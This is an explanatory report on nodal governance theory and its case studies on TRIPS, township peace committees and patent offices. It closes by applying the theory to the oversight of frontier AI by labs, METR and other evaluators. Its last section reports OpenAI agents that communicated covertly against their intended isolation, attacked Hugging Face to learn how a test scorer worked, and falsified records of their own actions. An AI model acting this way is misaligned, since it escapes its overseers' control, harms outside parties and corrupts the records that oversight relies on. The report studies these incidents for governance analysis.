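# Nodal governance theory and the networked governance of AI

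## What is nodal governance?

Nodal governance is a theory about who governs social life and by what means. Scott Burris, Peter Drahos and Clifford Shearing set it out in "Nodal Governance", a 2005 article in the *Australian Journal of Legal Philosophy*. They defined governance as managing the course of events in a social system, whoever does it. By that definition, government departments, drug companies, charities and street gangs all govern. They call each such organised site a node, and they hold that power goes to the nodes that can gather resources and get other nodes to lend theirs. Researchers have since used the theory to study ports, water management, child protection, art theft and the safety of taxi drivers. The theory also suits AI, because companies, outside testers, campaigners and several governments now share oversight of the most capable systems, but hardly anyone has yet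 explicitly applied it there.

### The giant with the sword

Nodal governance theory rejects the view that the state alone governs. Holley and Shearing's *A nodal perspective of governance* illustrates this view with the frontispiece that Abraham Bosse made for Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* in 1651. It shows a giant, whose body is made up of the bodies of his people, standing over a landscape. The crosier in his left hand represents his legitimacy as a ruler, and the sword in his right represents his ability to overcome resistance. Holley and Shearing find the same view of the state in the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, whose parties conceived of each state as the exclusive authority within its territory, and in Max Weber's definition of the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. Champions of the minimal state and of the welfare state disagree about how much governing should be done, but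 they agree that the state should do it.

Holley and Shearing argue that the Hobbesian account of the state was never a satisfactory description. They point to James Scott's history of the hill peoples of Zomia, an upland region of South-East Asia, who for some 2,000 years deliberately organised themselves to keep states at a distance. *Changes in Governance* (Burris, Kempa and Shearing, 2008), a survey of research across several disciplines, reports that scholars now regard the Hobbesian state as a "grossly inaccurate caricature". Most of its evidence is recent. In some communities a private corporation is the government for all practical purposes. Amnesty International constrains states by publicising its reports in the world's media, and transnational companies do so by threatening to move their capital. State agencies work more or less independently rather than as a single actor, often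 at cross-purposes, and they sometimes pass on decisions that somebody else made.

Burris and colleagues say the Hobbesian ideal peaked in the mid-twentieth century and has declined since, but they note that many scholars think the line between public and private was only ever an aspiration. Nodal governance describes a particular era if states once held a monopoly on governing, and governing in general if they never did. The 2005 definition fits the second reading better because it doesn't specify a period.

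The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that central planning could not work because the state would never have the local knowledge to plan well, and he looked to market prices for coordination instead. John Braithwaite (2008), in *Regulatory Capitalism*, doubts that Hayek was right about the mass-production economies of that time. But Burris and colleagues find a version of his argument throughout the governance literature, which holds that social systems have become too complex, diverse and particular for anyone to manage from the top. Nodal theorists share that premise, but Holley and Shearing note that nodes do too much planning for the result to count as spontaneous order in Hayek's sense. Many organisations plan at once, each with partial knowledge, and they interfere with one another.

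### Policing, patents and public health

Shearing, a criminologist, came to the idea through private security. In the early 1980s he and Philip Stenning documented the industry's growth and the spread of what they called mass private property, places such as malls and theme parks that admit the public on the owner's terms. They then studied how Disney World keeps its visitors in order. By 2001 Shearing was writing of a "nodal conception of governance".

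Drahos studied intellectual property, particularly how a handful of American companies got a global agreement on it, TRIPS, through the world trade talks. *Expanding Intellectual Property's Empire* (Drahos 2003) already describes that agreement as an output of "private nodal governance". Burris, a law professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, worked on public health. The 2004 volume of the *Temple Law Review* included a paper on governance by Drahos and another by Burris. The three lines of work met at the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet) at the Australian National University, although some of the research there predates RegNet. The policing strand remains the largest, and Holley and Shearing say that most of the argument about the theory's value has taken place among people who study police and security.

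### Nodes and networks

The fullest definition of a node comes from a 2007 book by Jennifer Wood and Shearing, which Holley and Shearing quote at length. Nodes are organisational sites that "bring together and harness ways of thinking and acting", where people intentionally try to shape the flow of events. A traffic jam would not count as a node, because it changes the course of events for thousands of people without anyone intending it. The definition excludes little else. Nodes pursue many kinds of objectives in many ways, and they mobilise and resist one another as they do so. Burris and colleagues require only that a node be an institution, formal or informal, with "at least a toe-hold in a governance network". For Holley and Shearing, a node may be a state or part of one, a firm or one of its departments, a loose group, or an individual.

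A network consists of the ties through which nodes pass information, cooperate, resist and regulate one another. It need not have a centre, and its members need not share the same goals. Their roles vary by place and over time. Some ties depend on one person and may be lost when that person changes jobs. In a study of public and private security in Montreal, which Braithwaite cites, the criminologist Benoît Dupont found that a single individual accounted for 52 per cent of the bridges linking two organisations.

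The sociologist Manuel Castells, whose work on the "network society" made the vocabulary of networks popular, treats a node as the point where flows within a network intersect. On that view the network comes first. Nodal theorists reverse the order: a node has capacity, knowledge and resources of its own, and it may use them with or without many ties to anyone else. Holley and Shearing credit the 2005 article with recognising "Robinson Crusoe" nodes, which govern in relative isolation. A remote monastery that feeds, disciplines and judges its own members would be one. (The toe-hold definition sits awkwardly with this, since Crusoe had no network to get a toe into. "Relative" has to carry some weight.)

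The disagreement with Castells affects research methods. Dupont and Wood (2014), in *Urban Security, from Nodes to Networks*, want researchers to measure the strength of the ties between nodes and to give equal attention to the reasoning, knowledge and capacities within each node. A chart of contacts might show that a mall's security manager telephones the police every Friday, but not what the manager or the police want from the call.

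### Four elements and a shopping centre

Theorists analyse a node by examining four elements, which Holley and Shearing trace to a 2003 book by Les Johnston and Shearing and to the 2005 article. A shopping centre that polices its own premises can illustrate these elements.

*Mentalities* are the ways people in a node think about the outcome they want. A police officer who sees a teenager pocket a lipstick is likely to think of an offence and an offender. The centre's manager is more likely to think about stock and whether a scene will put off other shoppers, and so may prefer a quiet word and a ban to an arrest. Braithwaite retells Shearing's story of a factory where workers kept taking tools home. The factory declared the tools a library instead of defining this as theft and punishing it. Workers could borrow what they liked as long as they returned it soon, and they did. The new method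 followed from a change in how people there understood the problem.

*Technologies* are the methods a node uses, and they need not involve machines. The shopping centre uses cameras and patrols, but also a code of conduct posted by the entrance, banning notices, and benches placed to discourage long stays.

*Resources* are the economic, social or cultural means a node can use. Rent from the shops pays the guards. A good relationship with the local police commander is also a resource, as is a reputation for safety, which helps to keep tenants.

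*Institutions* are the structures that let a node use the other three. Here they would include the management company, its contract with the security firm, the control room and the leases that bind each shop to common rules. All of these rely on property law, which, as Burris and colleagues explain, entitles owners to set and enforce standards of behaviour and surveillance on their land, free of the constitutional limits that apply only to public authorities.

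The boundaries between the four elements are not sharp. The owner's right to exclude people, for example, could be classed under resources or institutions, and the definitions don't settle which. This would be a serious fault if the elements were variables for measurement, but it matters less because researchers use them more like a checklist for fieldwork. Holley and Shearing say that researchers fill it in from documents, observation, interviews and focus groups.

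In the shopping centre, private guards often call in the public police to do their bidding, and property law makes it difficult for those police to enter and intervene uninvited. Burris and colleagues conclude that in such places the security industry and its clients govern the police "in an important sense", a relationship that the picture of the giant would hide. The qualification is necessary because the owner's power to exclude depends on law that a state makes and enforces. This dependence matters to critics who think the theory neglects the state.

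### Enrolment and superstructural nodes

The guards' call to the police is an example of enrolment, which means getting another actor to use its capacities, authority or contacts for one's own aim. Enrolment explains how a node with few resources can govern much stronger ones. Burris and colleagues describe the World Health Organization as one of the weakest international agencies. Yet it governed China's response to the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, by enrolling the global media. The media spread the news, and businesses began to withhold investment. Braithwaite gives a smaller-scale example from Britain, where nursing home inspectors had weak legal powers and little money. They published scathing reports online, and banks became reluctant to lend to the homes concerned.

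The banks acted without being ordered to, because they had their own reasons to avoid a badly run borrower and the inspectors gave them the information to act on. Relying on other people's motives in this way lets weak actors enrol them with few resources. It also makes enrolment unreliable, since a bank that saw profit in a bad home would presumably have lent to it.

Some nodes in a network are much better placed than others to enrol other actors. Drahos coined the term superstructural node for one that joins actors from several networks, so that they can pool their networks' resources and direct them to a common plan. He called such nodes "the command centers of networked governance". A superstructural node has no coercive force of its own and depends on what its members bring, but other networks may need to enrol it to use its power or contacts.

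### Who governs, and who should

Burris and colleagues distinguish two problems. The Description Problem is to give the most accurate account, rather than the formal one, of where governance is located and how people exercise it. The Prescription Problem is how to reform or replace institutions that no longer do their job. Nodal theorists investigate the Description Problem case by case. They do not assume that the state or any other kind of node has priority, so a finding that the state dominates some field would not contradict their theory.

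Solving the first problem does not solve the second. Burris and colleagues count organised crime syndicates and Al Qaida as agencies of governance, plainly without meaning it as praise. They call governance good when it delivers good results, and also when its processes meet accepted standards of justice. A node can deliver good results through unjust processes, or follow just processes and deliver poor results.

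Shearing has nevertheless long had a prescription in mind. *Nodal Governance, Democracy, and the New 'Denizens'*, which he wrote with Wood, locates the main virtue of nodal governance in its emphasis on local capacity and knowledge, and proposes using it to give poor communities more control over their own affairs. In a passage that Braithwaite quotes, Wood and Shearing report from their work with very poor communities that people who meet to deliberate discover resources they already have, including some they can use to enrol more powerful actors. This is encouraging, but it does not provide a standard for deciding which nodes ought to have power. Holley and Shearing accept that the theory may lack a normative model, and make the more modest claim that an accurate description lets people see possible reforms that a state-centred one would conceal.

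### Two neighbouring theories

Nodal theorists call their own view polycentric, so it differs from the polycentric governance of Vincent and Elinor Ostrom in emphasis. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word for metropolitan areas with many centres of decision-making. The political scientist Michael McGinnis stresses that they did not presume the result would be orderly. Their term describes how a whole system is arranged, whereas nodal theorists start inside a single centre and examine how its people think, what resources they have and whom they can enrol.

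Responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book, is a theory of when to persuade and when to punish. A regulator starts with persuasion, at the base of a pyramid. If the firm does not reform, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Wood and Shearing object that people who think in pyramids look up and down for tools and neglect the partners beside them. Braithwaite accepts much of this objection, but he rejects the more common complaint that responsive regulation concerns only what state regulators should do, because the 1992 book has a chapter on third parties. He also credits Drahos with a version of the pyramid in which a weak regulator escalates by enrolling more and stronger partners.

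Even that version relies on escalation. Braithwaite's example of moving sideways instead comes from Timor-Leste in 2006, where gangs of young men were attacking each other and the police with rocks and metal darts. The Portuguese riot police had rubber bullets and firearms, and could call on foreign troops if those failed. They also knew of a nun whom both sides loved, and they brought her forward under their shields to reason with the leaders. She could not threaten anyone with a penalty. Braithwaite says that by bringing her in, the police created a node of governance that reduced the violence.

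## How does one node come to govern others?

The Portuguese police in Timor-Leste enrolled a nun to calm a confrontation. Enrolment on a far larger scale produced TRIPS, the 1994 agreement that obliges every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to meet minimum standards for patents, copyright and trade marks. The United States had much to gain because it exported more intellectual property than any other country. Drahos finds it puzzling that most of the hundred or so other governments in the talks also signed, even though they could expect their countries to pay more for medicines and technology.

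### Pfizer and the trade talks

The drug company Pfizer had invested more in developing countries than most of its rivals, and it was losing sales there. India's 1970 patent law covered the process for making a drug but not the drug itself, so an Indian manufacturer that found another process could legally sell the same medicine. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite 2004), developing countries never supplied much more than 10 to 12 per cent of Pfizer's sales. But Indian firms had begun to export, and their prices led to awkward questions about what patients paid elsewhere.

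In the early 1980s a few people in Washington had the idea of bringing intellectual property into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty, which had a procedure for settling disputes. The existing forum for intellectual property was the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries held a majority. Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, became one of the idea's leading advocates.

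He and his colleagues began with what Drahos calls network activation, which means using existing ties. Pratt gave speeches to business forums. Pfizer's president sat on the board of the drug manufacturers' association, and the company's general counsel headed the intellectual property committee of the US Council for International Business. The president of Pfizer's international arm chaired the American side of the business committee that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The executives persuaded these bodies, one after another, to support a trade-based approach. But only governments could put a subject on the agenda of trade talks.

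Reaching governments required a different operation, interlinking, which joins separate networks. This happened through the Advisory Committee on Trade Negotiations, which Congress had set up in 1974 to keep official trade objectives in line with the interests of American commerce. The committee could only advise, but it had direct access to the US trade representative, who negotiates for the country. Pratt joined in 1979 and became chair in 1981, and John Opel, the chairman of IBM, led its task force. The committee urged the government to use all its leverage, including aid money and American votes on World Bank loans. The government began writing intellectual property into its investment treaties, and the Secretary of State raised the subject with the prime minister of Singapore.

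Europe was harder to persuade. A new round of trade talks needed agreement among the "Quad" of the United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada. Clayton Yeutter, the trade representative from 1985, told Pratt and Opel that he found no real support there for merging intellectual property with trade. Ministers were to meet at Punta del Este in Uruguay in September 1986 to launch the round. In March of that year Pratt and Opel formed the Intellectual Property Committee, a coalition of thirteen American companies that included Pfizer, IBM, General Motors, Monsanto and Warner Communications.

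The companies' chief executives contacted their counterparts in Europe and Japan, activating another network, this one small and very senior. The committee sent delegations to Europe in June and to Japan in August. European and Japanese companies then pressed their own governments, and this interlinked the American campaign with business and government networks abroad. The ministers' declaration of 20 September contained a mandate to negotiate on intellectual property. Two years later the American, European and Japanese business groups published a joint draft of the agreement they wanted.

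Drahos describes the trade advisory committee as "pivotal". It also fits the definition of a superstructural node that he gave in a 2004 paper, since it connected a corporate network to the government's. The Intellectual Property Committee fits the definition too, because it linked drug, computer, car and film companies to one another and to industry abroad. The companies created the Intellectual Property Committee themselves, but the trade advisory committee owed its position to an act of Congress, which fits poorly with Drahos's description of TRIPS as an output of private nodal governance.

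### Would threats have been enough?

A simpler explanation is that the United States used its trade power until other countries gave in. Drahos and Braithwaite themselves say that it "crushed" the resistance of developing countries. During the 1980s Washington negotiated separately with countries such as South Korea and Brazil, and there were suggestions that it would ease off if they accepted TRIPS. (In the 1990s it did more of this, not less.)

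The trade representative had American trade power behind him, but he made no progress with the rest of the Quad until companies there asked their governments for the same thing. This suggests that threats were not what persuaded Europe and Japan. The evidence isn't conclusive, because his office kept lobbying those governments during the same six months. European and Japanese companies with valuable patents of their own may also have needed little persuading.

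Even in developing countries, threats were only one reason for accepting TRIPS. Drahos (2005) recalls asking a senior official in Seoul why Korea had agreed to it. "Because we were ignorant," the official replied. In New Delhi he heard fine speeches against the agreement but found no plan for resisting it. He also mentions rewards, such as foreign travel, for officials who went along. Some policymakers from developing countries said they had accepted TRIPS in exchange for an agreement on agriculture. Drahos and Braithwaite reject this explanation because the agriculture agreement gave those countries nothing comparable, but their governments could still have signed because they expected more from it.

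Trade power probably explains much of why poorer countries signed. The nodal account adds an explanation of how the United States, with European and Japanese help, came to use that power to promote patent protection. Pfizer's executives could not impose tariffs themselves, so they enrolled the US government, which could threaten other countries with them.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without Pfizer. The American government had such a large export interest that it might have taken up the cause anyway, and Drahos follows a campaign that succeeded without comparing it with any that failed. The same advisory committee also pushed for trade rules on services and investment, and a study of how those fared would be a better test. Such research is needed because nodal theory leaves the influence of each node to be determined case by case.

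### Peace committees

Pfizer's executives started with seats on half a dozen useful committees, while most people have none. Shearing and Wood call this a "governance disparity" that parallels the gap in wealth, and they meant their proposal for poor communities as a response to it.

Shearing had begun putting the idea into practice in 1997 in Zwelethemba, a township of about 30,000 people in South Africa's Western Cape. He and a few colleagues held public meetings there, then spent two years working with the residents to develop a procedure for settling disputes. The justice minister and the national police commissioner endorsed the experiment. It produced the peace committee, a group of five to twenty residents who offer to help their neighbours resolve disputes.

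Cartwright and Jenneker (2010), in *Governing Security*, describe how a committee works. When someone brings it a dispute, such as one over an unpaid loan or a theft, at least three members take it on. They look into it and invite the disputants and anyone else who might help solve the problem to a gathering, usually held within days and often in a member's house. The members first read out a code that forbids them to use force, take sides or gossip. They hear from each disputant separately and lead a discussion of what happened and why, but they may not judge the case or label anyone a victim or an offender. No one has to apologise. If the group agrees on a plan to stop the problem recurring, everyone signs it, and the gathering closes with something like a song, a prayer or a dance.

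Wood, Shearing and Froestad (2011), in *Restorative Justice and Nodal Governance*, describe a woman and her mother-in-law whose neighbours feared that their quarrel would turn violent. The gathering arranged to move the younger couple's shack to a distant part of the township rather than try to reconcile the two women. The ban on force matters because groups that settle disputes outside the courts can turn into vigilantes. The criminologist Lucia Zedner sees this danger in nodal theorists' enthusiasm for empowering communities.

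The programme paid a committee for every gathering that followed the rules. The fee was 200 rand in 2004, according to Martin Wright's *Peace Committees In Troubled Communities*. Cartwright and Jenneker say that two-thirds went to the members who ran the gathering and one-third to a fund for local projects. Wright, reporting a talk by Cartwright, instead gives the split as 30 per cent to members, 30 per cent to small-business loans, 30 per cent to community projects and 10 per cent to administration. An average gathering involved between five and six members, so each took home less than 25 rand under either split. The designers avoided salaries because they feared creating a layer of paid experts out of touch with their neighbours. But paying per gathering rewards volume, so the programme audited the committees' reports and occasionally decertified a member or a whole committee.

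The programme counted 47,340 gatherings between February 2000 and November 2009, and reported that over 96 per cent produced a plan. In exit interviews from 31,696 cases, 99 per cent of the people asked thought the process had been fair. Wood and colleagues caution that they could not verify these figures. The organisation that ran the scheme also conducted the interviews, as each gathering closed, which would not have encouraged people to complain.

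Jan Froestad, one of the three, drew 25 cases at random from three committees and tried to find out whether the disputants had kept to their plans for three to six months. He reached at least one side in 17 cases, and in 16 of these the people he spoke to confirmed that the agreement had held. The outcomes of the other eight cases are unknown. Twenty-two disputants strongly supported the process and four had mixed or negative feelings about it. Wood and colleagues call his findings consistent with the programme's 96 per cent, although that figure measures how often disputants made a plan rather than whether they kept to it.

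In a later article, *Meditative Reflections on Nils Christie's "Words on Words"*, Froestad and Shearing (2013) make the much stronger claim that the committees handled over 40,000 conflicts in the programme's final year and that none escalated into violence. That number is inconsistent with the programme's own running total, which Cartwright and Jenneker put at over 11,000 by February 2005 and which stood at 47,340 near the end of 2009. Presumably most quarrels about debts or chickens would not have led to violence anyway. The published figures suggest that people who used the committees liked them and mostly kept their agreements, but without a comparison with townships that had no committee, the effect on violence is unknown.

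Shearing and his colleagues wanted the committees to govern as well as mediate. When members noticed the same problem behind many disputes, they could hold a separate meeting about it and use the project fund to pay local people to address it, for example by building a playground. The programme recorded 346 of these activities in nearly ten years, or about one for every 137 gatherings, although about 42,000 people took part in them.

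### What the committees could trade

Settling disputes gave the committees something that stronger nodes wanted. In Nkqubela township, the police had closed their station for lack of resources, and residents were pressing the area's police commissioner to restore the service. The commissioner approached the programme in April 2002. The building reopened that October as a Community Peace Centre, where the police handled crimes and emergencies and the peace committee took disputes that did not need an officer. Wright reports that 66 per cent of people in exit interviews would otherwise have gone to the police, so the committees were saving the police a good deal of work. Wood and colleagues found, however, that committee members were wary of becoming a tool of the police.

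The committees also used the threat of the law. At a gathering about domestic violence, a husband who had kicked his wife in the mouth began to admit his part in the trouble only after a member pointed out that the matter could go to the police. The model requires members to refrain from threats, but this seems to have been one. Like Pfizer's executives, the committees had no coercive power of their own and got results partly by drawing on a state's.

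Braithwaite thinks that weak actors can do this deliberately. His *Methods of Power for Development* (2004) draws on more than 500 interviews about global business regulation that he and Drahos conducted in the 1990s. In it, he identifies seven elements of American power and asks whether developing countries could acquire them. In a passage that Holley and Shearing quote, he argues that actors with "only puny sanctions" can confront the strong by adding stronger and stronger partners, as Drahos's version of the pyramid suggests.

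Farm workers near the town of McGregor planned something like this on a small scale. They wanted to meet a farmer who they said had no respect for them. One member of their peace committee suggested sending a fellow member first, then the programme's coordinator if that failed, and then the area's development worker. They chose a painter with a reputation for courage to go first. The farmer attended a gathering, and they reached a settlement.

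### Patent offices in poor countries

Strong nodes enrol weak ones too, and it can cost them very little. *Trust me* (Drahos, 2007) describes how the European, Japanese and American patent offices gave training, equipment and advice to their counterparts in developing countries. In 1989 the European office trained 66 people from these countries and sent out 28 experts, on a budget line of 5.9 million marks that also covered travel and meetings. Over the years the offices that received this help came to rely on the judgement of the big offices, which Drahos calls technocratic trust, and many would simply register a patent that one of the big offices had approved.

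The poorer offices had good reasons to accept. In *Interview with Professor Peter Drahos* (2010), published by SUEPO, the European office's staff union, Drahos explains that a country whose trade commitments require a patent law needs an office to run it, but a small, poor country cannot afford to examine applications properly. Some examiners he met saw the danger of copying the big offices but felt powerless to do anything about it. In *The Global Governance of Knowledge* (2010), for which he studied 45 countries, Drahos argues that patent offices now belong to a private governance network that serves multinational companies.

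Thailand had one of the few campaigns strong enough to fight back. In January 1998 its patent office granted the American company Bristol-Myers Squibb a broad patent on a form of the HIV drug didanosine, and the government's own drug manufacturer had to stop making a generic version. Activists who doubted that the patent was valid went to court, where the Thai patent office intervened in ways that favoured the company. The company withdrew the patent in December 2003, but the case ended in a settlement, so the activists never got the court ruling they wanted on the patent's validity.

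Drahos prefers to stop doubtful patents before an office grants them. In 1999, Brazil began to require the national health agency's consent for every drug patent. The agency had its own technical experts and could refuse applications that the patent office was ready to grant. Drawing on the 2010 book, Holley and Shearing say that weak patent offices can compete with multinationals only if they enrol others to help examine applications, which also makes the offices more legitimate. In the interview, Drahos names health departments, competition authorities and civil society as possible partners.

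Many of these possible partners knew nothing about patents. In Laos, a public health official assigned to take Drahos to the patent office led him to two wrong buildings before they found it.

### When a weak node succeeds

The weak nodes that did well could offer a stronger node something it lacked. The Nkqubela committee could handle quarrels for the police, and Brazil's health experts could judge whether a new drug was a real advance. These weak nodes also had an ally that could lend them power, and it helped if the ally's interests already matched theirs, as with the banks and the British nursing homes. Stamina also mattered. The Thai campaign needed lawyers, money and activists for almost six years, and Drahos thinks few other developing countries had a health movement capable of that.

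A node that gains an ally can later lose it. The peace committees relied at first on a Swedish foundation and the Finnish embassy, and later on South Africa's national government. By the end of 2009, more than 250 schools and their surrounding communities were using the model, and the programme planned to extend it across the Western Cape and then the country. But the composition of the government had changed. It withdrew its support, and the work stopped just before Christmas.

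## Who oversees frontier AI, and what power does each have over the others?

A few companies, known as frontier labs, make the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's models or examine its safety practices. Anyone can test a model that a lab has released, but evaluators can see how the lab trains and uses its unreleased models only if the lab gives them access. They depend on the labs much as South Africa's peace committees depended on a government that could withdraw its support.

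*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) criticises laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sort AI systems by risk and regulate the riskiest most heavily. Fry argues that nobody can calculate the probability of many AI harms, and that the risk categories reflect the priorities of whoever draws them up. Fry uses the 2005 article on nodal governance only when suggesting future research, to make the point that officials and laws are just some of the influences on a regulated company. Fry then discusses "smart regulation", a related approach that uses third parties such as trading partners and campaign groups as surrogate regulators, but does not identify the nodes that govern AI. An earlier survey by Michael Veale, Kira Matus and Robert Gorwa (2023) covers both public and private AI governance.

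The table below applies the theory's four elements to frontier AI. Both the table and the judgements after it about who has enrolled whom are this report's own, not Fry's or the nodal theorists'.

| Node | Mentalities | Technologies | Resources | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Safety matters, and so does keeping up with competitors | Internal testing and monitoring; decisions to release a model or hold it back | Models, computing power, money, inside knowledge | Companies with boards, investors and written safety policies |
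| Independent evaluators | The public should know what risks the labs are taking | Tests, on-site investigations, published reports | Expertise, reputation, access granted by labs | Nonprofits and firms with agreements with labs |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous AI is a matter of public security | Tests, research, advice to ministers | Public money, technical staff, official contacts | Government departments |
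| Legislatures and courts | Companies should answer to the law | Statutes, hearings, judgments | Power to compel and punish | Constitutions and legal procedure |
| Civil society | People outside the industry should have a say | Campaigns, open letters, research | Public attention, well-known supporters | Charities and loose coalitions |
| Lab employees | Many worry about the pace of development | Petitions, internal dissent, resignation | Inside knowledge, scarce skills | Employment contracts, informal networks |

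The rows overlap, most obviously because employees run the labs. Employees have their own row because they may want something their managers don't.

Labs and evaluators each have something the other needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to account to the public for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. An evaluator can examine the secret material and publish a conclusion that outsiders have some reason to believe. A lab can't produce that credibility by itself, however much money it has.

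### METR's position

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that spun out of the Alignment Research Center in 2023. Its stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. This mentality resembles that of the British nursing home inspectors.

METR's technologies include testing finished models, reviewing the labs' own risk reports, and attacking the labs' defences to find weaknesses. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

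METR has also spread a method for others to use. In September 2023 the team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, described the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", in which a lab commits in writing to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. By February 2025 METR listed published safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A nodal theorist would want to know whether and how a small nonprofit's idea shaped these policies. The list alone doesn't establish that it did, since companies had other reasons to write them and governments were also asking about safety.

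METR doesn't depend on the labs for its income. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out compensation from companies for its risk assessments. The labs do give it free use of their models and access to information that nobody else can supply. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which was possible because those models were already public.

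Outside evaluators have to negotiate with companies for access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. In return, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and they could leave the exercise silently. METR had little power to insist on better terms, because a company that disliked them could have declined to take part.

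### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. To pass, an agent had to submit a code proving that it had broken into its target. The agents worked out how to generate these codes within hours, but they expected the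 automated scorer to reject a code obtained by the wrong route. As far as METR could tell, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. (OpenAI had apparently never built the check they were trying to get round.)

METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all small-scale. This matters to anyone who relies on such records for oversight, including METR. Hugging Face could presumably detect the intrusion itself, but OpenAI held the transcripts that showed what the agents were trying to achieve.

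The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had put together its datasets, and again after they pointed out that the material was incomplete. By the end, OpenAI had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR had no power to demand this extra material and got it by explaining to OpenAI privately what was missing.

OpenAI still controlled much of what METR could investigate and publish. It set the dates under investigation, which left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could redact any non-public information, although METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.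 METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what the report noted. The investigation also had technical limits, since the transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The best evidence of OpenAI's influence is in a footnote, where METR says it was aware that its conduct might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR says this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI didn't need to make threats to have this influence, because METR was already thinking about its next investigation, which would need a company's agreement.

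According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI provided some of this in August, including many transcripts and answers from staff. Searching the training data might show whether training had encouraged the agents to cheat, which the August investigation could not determine.

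### Who sets the terms?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise soon afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge, while NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that it also followed the alarm over the Hugging Face attack. Both events could have influenced OpenAI, which would have had to justify refusing outside scrutiny just after such an incident, when its main competitor had accepted it.

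Both chief executives promised that the evaluators would have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for lab employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another source told Reuters that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property may also be needed to judge how dangerous a model is.

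Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

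A review that METR published three weeks later gives some idea of how much freedom an evaluator can have. Anthropic had concluded in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automating its own AI research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed about the risk from the models that existed in mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Because METR could tell readers about redactions, Anthropic had a reason to make fewer of them.

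METR's access also had effects outside Anthropic. NPR reports that another of METR's November publications, on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development, led some people in the field to call for new regulation. METR cannot regulate anyone, but it can supply evidence to people who want legislatures to do so.

OpenAI's programme began a month after Anthropic's and divides the work more finely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish independently,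 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors' contact with employees is a particular point of dispute. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Employees are the most likely to know what an outsider has missed, and some would probably keep quiet if their employer had to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

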